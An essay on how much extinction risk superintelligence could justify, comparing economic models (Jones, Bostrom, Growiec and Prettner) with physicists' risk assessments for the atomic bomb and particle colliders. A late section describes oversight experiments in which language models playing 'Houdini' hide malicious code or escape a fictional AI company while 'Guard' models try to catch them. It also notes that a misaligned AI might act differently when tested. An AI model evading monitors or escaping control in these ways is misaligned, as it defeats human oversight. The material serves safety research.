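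Almost all of the 26.5% in the bottom row comes from the assumption that AI halves the death rate, and very little comes from growth. A rough calculation that ignores growth gives nearly the same result. The model discounts the future by 1% a year plus the death rate, so a future without AI is worth 1/0.02, or 50 units, and a future with longer lives is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. The gamble breaks even when the chance of surviving it is 50/67, which is a 25% risk of extinction.

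### The 97% break-even

Nick Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to future generations, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyses the risk of building superintelligence from a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice, he counts the people alive today. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because people will die even without superintelligence, at a rate of 170,000 a day. He prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a fatal heart condition.

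His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With a chance *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

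The break-even risk depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The calculation gives every year of life equal value, regardless of who gets it or how many years they already have. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, the model would also justify a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, an outcome few people would call a success.

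### Launching later

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch each year, while people continue to die of other causes. If *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one (1/1400) and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

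$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

| Research cuts the risk each year by | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | about 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | about 4 years |

So the 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, the highest risk worth taking can be far lower, though it is still much higher than for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. In the earlier example of a developer facing a 10% risk, minimising the chance of extinction meant waiting 14 years. Under Bostrom's formula, the developer would launch after about five weeks, at a risk of 9.8%.

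One of the inputs also overstates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it means that 2.5% of the world's population dies each year. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites amount to only about 0.8% a year, because most people alive today are decades from old age. With 0.8% in the formula, and research cutting the risk by 10% a year, launching today would be right only if the risk were below about 6%, not 19%.

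Bostrom then adds three complications, which also change the simple choice between now and never:

- *Discounting.* If people care 3% less about each later year, most of the 1,400 years count for little, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.
- *Better lives.* If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the break-even rises again to 72%.
- *Diminishing value of years.* If each extra year is worth less than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics, it falls to 61%.

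The last adjustment is mild, since someone with those preferences would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the discounted value of their remaining life. Bostrom himself thinks few people would take such a bet at 50%, and probably few would at 40%.

There would still be a case for waiting if life after superintelligence were even better. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34%. Above that level, the improvement in people's chances of reaching that future outweighs the loss from delay.

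In his most detailed model, he assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best policy in the model is often to pause at that point for a few months to a few years, and sometimes to get there faster. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, developers test the system repeatedly and launch sooner if it keeps passing. The simulated tests are usually good enough to distinguish a terrible system from a promising one, but not to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

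Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. No one controls the timing of superintelligence, and a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. The break-even figure refers to the chance of extinction, and he thinks the tolerable chance of *misalignment* could be higher, since a misaligned system might not kill everyone. That is true if only deaths are counted, but it leaves out what life would be like for survivors under a system they could not control.

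### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a model much like Jones's. They ask what risk a "benevolent social planner" would tolerate on humanity's behalf. In their model, if AI does not control the economy, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. If AI does control the economy, there is some chance that everyone dies immediately, and otherwise consumption grows by 30% a year. AI does not lengthen lives, and the planner discounts the future at 3%.

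The planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 45% with log utility, 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5, which the economists consider realistic, and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. Moving from log utility to risk aversion of 2 cuts the tolerable risk by a factor of almost 40,000. In the comparable column of Jones's table, the same change cuts it by a factor of seven.

Most of this difference comes from how much better each model assumes it is to be alive than dead. Jones sets this so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with how much people pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life at the subsistence level is worth the same as being dead, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Their published results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, as if someone living on $47,000 a year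 could survive on $1. This makes a year of life extraordinarily valuable when risk aversion is high. The last column below shows their results recalculated with Jones's value.

| Risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk tolerated | Risk tolerated if that value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

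The tiny figures are therefore weak evidence that society should refuse a risk of 1%. Someone could still defend a value far above six, because that figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to individuals, and no market shows what they would pay to save humanity. But that argument is about how bad extinction is, and they would have to defend it separately.

A more robust finding from Growiec and Prettner is that, even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is about 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30% a year it delays reaching each level of wealth by about seven years. Growiec and Prettner put actual spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to zero percent of world consumption. Under any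 of these assumptions, it would be worth spending far more to make AI safer before accepting the risk.

### People who do not exist yet

A serious argument for the person-affecting view is that people who are never born don't miss anything, while those dying of cancer today lose a great deal. But the view would also let one generation risk the whole human future in order to live longer. If people in 1800 had faced Bostrom's choice and accepted a 90% risk of extinction, almost certainly nobody now alive would have been born, and the view would not count any of those missing lives as a loss.

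Giving future people even a little weight changes the 97% figure dramatically. Suppose extinction would also destroy *F* years of future people's lives for each person alive today, and that AI would make no difference to those lives if humanity survived. Launching now then beats never launching if

$$x < \frac{1400-40}{1400+F}$$

Bostrom's earlier figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives equals 1.25 million lives for each person now alive, or 100 million years of life if each lasts 80 years.

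| Weight of a future person's year compared with a living person's | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Equal | about 1 in 74,000 |

The bottom figure would be higher if AI also improved the lives of future people. If it made their whole future 10% better, a risk of up to 9% would be worth taking even if future people were given equal weight, provided the alternative was never to build AI. But future people would get nearly all of that improvement even if the launch were delayed by 50 years. Anyone who gives them substantial weight would therefore be sensible to compare launching now with a later and safer launch, which favours waiting until the risk is very low.

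When Jones lowers the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. The second figure is so high partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that a high risk can be acceptable even without faster population growth, since doubling a fixed lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50% with no discounting. In both cases, though, he assumes that a society that declines to take the risk never gets another chance at longer lives.

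In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving future people out of his analysis. Bostrom says that an impersonal analysis must wait for future work, which Häggström regards as a kind of deniability clause against the reckless conclusions that readers may draw. He thinks researchers are responsible for which half of an argument they publish first, particularly if there may be no time to publish the second.

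Responding online to similar complaints, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Both points are reasonable, but they don't support the 97% figure. On the simple calculation above, a government that cares a thousand times more about a living person than a future one would still refuse a 2% risk. Keeping the 97% figure requires giving future people almost no weight, or combining the two views in some way other than adding up years of life.

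Jones also acknowledges that his model counts only individual risk, which makes a 10% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify a stricter cutoff.

### What moves the answer

No single model is responsible for the whole range of results. Changing one assumption at a time within each model shows which ones matter most:

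| Assumption | Change | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value of extra wealth (Jones, growth only) | from almost log utility to γ = 3 | from 35% to 1.9% |
| Longer lives (Jones, γ = 3) | from none to a halved death rate | from 1.9% to 26.5% |
| Value of a year of life (Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5) | from 430 years of consumption to 6 | from 0.28% to 16% |
| The alternative (Bostrom) | from never launching to waiting while the risk falls by 10% a year | from 97% to 19% |
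| Future people (Bostrom's simplest model) | from no weight to a thousandth of full weight | from 97% to 1.3% |

Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% as the risk of a single launch would find the gamble worthwhile under some of these settings and indefensible under others. Evidence can somewhat narrow the range of plausible values in the first three rows, because economists can study how people trade money against risk and doctors can study what might extend life. The fourth row depends on how fast safety research progresses, which is very hard to forecast. The fifth is a moral question that better data will not settle.

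### People with different interests

All three models average over people who would choose differently. In Jones's model with γ at 2, an American with half the average consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth. An American with twice the average should refuse even a 1% risk, because they have more to lose and less to gain.

Age matters more in Bostrom's timing model. If research were cutting the extinction risk by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would want to launch the AI once the risk fell below 48%. The average threshold is 19%, but a healthy 20-year-old would lose almost no expected years by waiting for research to lower the risk further, because they already have the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch.

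Bostrom discusses these conflicts and thinks that giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But a poor person's willingness to gamble partly reflects a lack of better options. The models leave out alternatives such as income support and existing medicine, which could help many of the same people without endangering anyone else.

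The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he says it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his forecast. He separately puts the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and gives a similar or higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity. He favours going ahead with "extreme caution".

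A Faust parameter separates how much risk a person would take from how much risk they think there is. It also shows how personal the benefit can be, even though the risk falls on everyone and not, as in Faust's case, only on the person who accepts it. With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and many of those people may have little interest in the questions that fascinate Aaronson.

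Häggström doubts that most people would want anything like the bargain in Bostrom's model. He guesses that if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject even 1% and find the question crazy, but he offers no survey to support this. He is right, however, that the model measures years and quality of life rather than what people want, which includes a future for their grandchildren's grandchildren.

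Bostrom anticipates part of this objection in his paper. He writes that stated preferences may be a poor guide to people's interests, because people can misjudge the facts or misunderstand what is good for them. He adds that old people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake may be roughly balanced by young people who want to save their grandparents. Häggström replies that overriding people's wishes for their own good is paternalism, which he finds unacceptable when it may carry a 95% chance of killing everyone. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate matter from whether the gamble is a good one.

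### Benefits that may not arrive

In these models, if AI doesn't kill everyone, it delivers rapid growth, longer lives or both. Jones says he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. With 5% growth, the highest yearly extinction risk at which AI is worth starting would fall from 1.7% to 0.8%.

Bostrom's simplest result holds up even when the benefit is very uncertain. If surviving the launch gives only a 10% chance of 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise live their usual 40 more years, the average is still 176 years and the break-even risk is 77%. With a 1% chance, the break-even risk is 25%. The possible gain is so large that even a small chance of it can justify a large risk of death on this calculation, which is also why extreme gambles were troubling in the case of the devil's tickets. The average also doesn't show how the benefit is distributed. If the treatment were certain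 to work but reached only one person in a hundred, the break-even risk would still be 25%, even though the other 99 would have risked their lives for no benefit.

The benefits might also come from safer technology. Medical benefits justify most of the risk that is acceptable in Jones's model when γ is 3. If narrower AI tools could halve the death rate without any danger of extinction, superintelligence would add only faster growth, and the acceptable risk would fall from 26.5% to about 1.6%. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough from another source could justify a much longer wait. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face some of the same delays, yet in his models the death rate falls on the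 day of the launch.

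## When physicists judged the risk of destroying the world

The economic models can give a limit on how much extinction risk the benefits of AI would justify, but the size of the risk has to be estimated separately. Physicists have tried to do this for other technologies. In the 1940s they asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and around 2000 they asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

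### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which could cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, took the idea seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile did the calculation himself and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

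Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, known as Trinity. (Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier version in 1943.) They reasoned that a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it:

1. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures. Konopinski and colleagues assumed that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a high figure for this reaction, and that nuclei fuse whenever they come close enough to touch.
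2. The hot nuclei share their energy with electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby.
3. The *safety factor* is the energy lost divided by the energy gained. The fire can spread only if the factor is below 1.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. That margin is thin when the whole world is at stake, but it came from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the true margin was wider. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one. That would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In an even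 larger fireball, radiation would carry off extra energy by colliding with hot electrons, an effect that Compton had discovered.

Konopinski and colleagues still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and wanted more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts at the time of Trinity. Later work supported the group's conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, found that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

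### Three in a million

The most quoted number from this episode is a limit of three in a million. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of catastrophe had been higher than that. She reported that it was slightly lower.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure. Konopinski and colleagues gave no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe answered through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might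 Blow Up the World* adds that many quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did say it. Compton never corrected the article, although it portrayed him as willing to gamble with humanity's future. His silence is weak evidence, since he died only three years later. There is no good evidence that anyone used three in a million as a limit in 1945.

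If Compton did consider a three-in-a-million risk of destroying the world acceptable, that shows only what one scientist thought in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that risk meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan and News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* give it as one in three million, nine times smaller than the original. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times larger than the original.

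### Colliders and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed public worries that the collider might create a black hole, but mentioned another danger that he called "speculative but quite respectable". The collisions might produce *strangelets*, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. A negatively charged strangelet could pull in ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth.

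Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and another colleague to assess the dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relied mainly on theory. A catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, last long enough in small lumps, carry a negative charge and form in a collision far too hot for it. The physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely, and compared the last to making an ice cube in a furnace.

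They also looked at collisions in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei that hit other nuclei as hard as the collider would. One fear was that a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state and destroy everything. About 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a chance of at most 2 in 10<sup>36</sup> that RHIC would cause such a disaster in that time.

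For strangelets, the evidence was that the Moon still exists. It has no atmosphere to shield it, and iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron in its surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times. But a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and would probably break up before it stopped, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues therefore counted only one lunar collision in a million, which left 10<sup>22</sup>. If none of these produced a dangerous strangelet, the chance per collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>, and for RHIC's whole life it is

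$$2\times10^{11}\times10^{-22}=2\times10^{-11}$$

This bound assumes that iron is a good enough substitute for gold, and that collisions at the lower energy of an older Brookhaven machine are at least as dangerous as RHIC's. Changing those assumptions makes the bound far weaker. Three other physicists, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, looked at stars instead. They argued that strangelets made in space would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae, which astronomers see only a few times per thousand years in each galaxy. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

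| Evidence | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, RHIC's energy | no useful bound | no useful bound |
| Stars: gold hitting gold, RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

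The argument from stars also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted a fraction of a second could do its damage at RHIC but would decay in space long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no purely observational bound was fully satisfactory and said their confidence came from the theory.

### How small is small enough?

Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but he criticised physicists for calling these bounds reassuring without asking what risk would be acceptable. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven team said that bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase, tightened the bounds by a factor of ten and said they would not judge what was acceptable. Dar and his colleagues' bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth within 500 million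 years, although they had said it made RHIC safe to run for that long.

A bound is the highest risk that the evidence allows, not an estimate of the actual risk. Kent therefore suggests asking whether people would go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound. The bound from stars is 1 in 50 million, which gives 120 expected deaths when multiplied by the world's population. He argues that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that this small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The leader of CERN's safety panel called the multiplication "absurd", but without a calculation like this it is hard to say why 1 in 50 million is small enough.

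Kent also noticed that the physicists had set even the lunar bounds low. Each bound was the level of risk at which the Moon would have suffered one disaster on average, but at that level it would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. To be 95% confident that the risk was no higher than their bounds, the physicists would have needed bounds about three times as high.

Kent based his own limit on British nuclear waste policy, which did not allow more than a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of an event that might kill about five people. Scaling this up to six billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. If future people count, he estimates that extinction would mean the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives, which tightens the limit to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. The 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> limit is roughly a thousand times stricter than the 1 in 800 billion implied by HSE's societal criterion,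 but both rely on a long extrapolation from small accidents. Kent's argument about 120 deaths is more persuasive because it needs no such extrapolation.

Kent also considered an "asteroid test", which people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed. Under this test, an artificial risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which he put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. Stuart Russell later made a similar comparison for AI. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, because people can try to deflect asteroids.

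Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments should put a price on extinction and weigh the expected loss against an experiment's benefits. RHIC was one of his examples. His approach meets the objection, which Kent partly accepts, that Kent's limits ignore what people gain from science. But the result for RHIC would depend heavily on which bound on the risk the analyst used. If each life is worth £2 million, the expected loss is £240,000 at the lowest bound in the table, £240 million at the bound from stars and £120 billion at the highest. The benefits are also hard to price, since nobody knows what a discovery in basic physics will lead to.

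### When the safety argument is wrong

The bounds also assume that the physicists made no mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only if its own reasoning is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen in two ways, either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so the total probability is

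$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then

$$P(X)=(10^{-9}\times0.999)+(10^{-3}\times10^{-3})\approx 1.001\times10^{-6}$$

For this reader, the true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report's argument is wrong, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a black-hole disaster. A reader with the same doubts about the argument would still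 put the total risk at about one in a million.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study that estimated journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The argument from stars took about 30 steps, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about a 0.3% chance of error overall. In 1954, the Castle Bravo bomb test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

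Like the estimates of natural extinction risk, the collider studies relied on a record of survival that might reflect luck, because only survivors can study it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. They corrected for the bias using estimates of when planets formed, and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

That episode supports the warning about errors, but it also shows a weakness in the formula, because nobody knows how to measure the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In this case the conclusion held despite the flaw, and the same would probably be true of an error in the atmosphere calculation. For a hazard that several branches of physics rule out, 1 in 1,000 may be far too high an estimate of that chance. Ord and colleagues admit that the value is very hard to estimate, but they think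 anyone who uses a very low one has to defend it.

The best way to reduce this part of the risk is to find further arguments that don't share the same weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings built their case for the LHC in this way:

- Several theories imply that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
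- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have made black holes that stopped inside the Earth.
- If they were stable and had no charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more analysis before the LHC started. They calculated that the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, assuming that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. Both colliders went on to run for years without harm, but we can't tell from that record whether the risk was one in a million or zero.

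The formula does not rule out every action. There is no known mechanism by which dropping a pencil would end the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. But the formula makes the strictest limits hard to meet. With the doubts in the worked example, no single argument could show that a risk was below one in a million, let alone Russell's 1 in 100 million.

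### What AI developers lack

The physicists had advantages that AI developers lack. They had well-tested theories of how nuclei repel each other and how electrons radiate, so they could calculate whether the danger remained under the worst plausible values. No comparable theory predicts which aims an AI system will acquire in training. The collider physicists could also examine billions of years of natural collisions, while nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. Nitrogen nuclei also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, which may not be true of a misaligned AI system.

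AI developers can at least study weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Kent suggested a similar approach for RHIC, running preliminary experiments before the full one. Studying weaker systems helps less if the danger appears only once a system is powerful enough to escape.

The published risk figures differ as well. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that risk managers often have to rely on experts' judgment for probabilities, and that those claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". The possibility of a flawed argument hardly changes an estimate of 10%, because the error could go either way. It matters much more to someone who thinks the risk is zero. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that AI cannot cause extinction, but would put the risk at 10% if that were wrong. The sceptic's overall estimate is then 1% of 10%, or 1 in 1,000.

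### The Compton constant

In 2025, Engels and colleagues at MIT, including Tegmark, proposed that AI researchers should calculate the risk from their work, as Compton supposedly did. They define the *Compton constant* as the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. Like Christiano's estimates, it covers loss of control rather than extinction.

They tried out a method on a plan for controlling superintelligence, but did not calculate the constant itself. In the plan, a trusted AI system supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. To measure how well this might work, they had language models play four games in which one model, the Guard, tried to catch or contain another, the Houdini. In one game the Houdini hid malicious code in a program and the Guard had to find it, and in another the Houdini tried to escape from a fictional AI company.

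They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to predict results. If the Guard's score in a game is *E<sub>G</sub>* and the Houdini's is *E<sub>H</sub>*, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

They then measured how fast each score rises as models become more capable in general, extended those trends to stronger models, and multiplied the chances of success at each step in the chain, since every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 64%.

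They considered a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, a gap at which people comparing two chatbots' answers would prefer the stronger one about ten times out of eleven. With the best number of links, supervision succeeded this often:

| Game | Supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate, in which the Guard judges two arguing models | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
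| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is worse than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reported that Tegmark had found a 90% likelihood that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat to humanity. That is close to the failure rate in the last two games, but those rates are poor evidence for a real-world forecast because the experimenters told the models to misbehave, the games were simple, and the escape happened only in a story that a third model narrated.

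Computing the constant properly would require realistic tests in place of games, and evidence that the trends continue for systems stronger than any yet tested. Researchers would also have to know whether failures at different links are independent, because a flaw that one system passed on to the next could defeat the whole chain. They would need to know how often the danger recurs, too. If each attempt at supervision carries a probability *p* of permanent loss of control and the attempts come at intervals of τ, Engels and colleagues calculate that control has an even chance of lasting for

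$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\times\tau$$

With a 10% risk every month, this *half-life* is less than seven months.

Tegmark wants the companies building superintelligence to calculate the constant, and says that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He thinks that if several companies agreed on a method, the results would create political pressure for safety measures. A shared method would make their figures easier to compare, but any flaw in it would affect them all. If the companies calculated a risk of one in a million, but there was a 10% chance that their shared model was wrong and a 10% risk of losing control in that case, the total risk would be about 1%.

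## Whether anyone could show that a limit is met

Any risk calculated in advance depends on a model that may be wrong, so a regulator might prefer to run the system and count its failures. This works for a water pump, which breaks often enough for testers to observe failures, but not when the limit is so strict that testers expect to see none.

### How long a test would take

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is then *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. After *n* hours with no failures, testers can rule out any rate that would have given them less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

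$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system runs for a thousand hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 per hour. Even if the system is perfect, those hours aren't enough to establish a lower rate with the same confidence.

| Limit | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years |
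| 1 in a billion per hour (aviation) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per year (HSE's ceiling for the public) | 30,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million per year (Russell's proposal) | 300 million years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

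AI systems are easier to copy, and a developer could test a million copies at once. But a limit on extinction risk covers all the copies in use together. If the developer also plans to deploy a million copies, each can be allowed only a millionth of the permitted risk, and showing that they meet HSE's ceiling would again take 30,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a method that takes into account what testers believed before the test. For a tester who starts with no opinion, a system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing has a *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and about one chance in a million of lasting a billion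 more. Testers can be more confident than this only if they had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

### Debugging and backups

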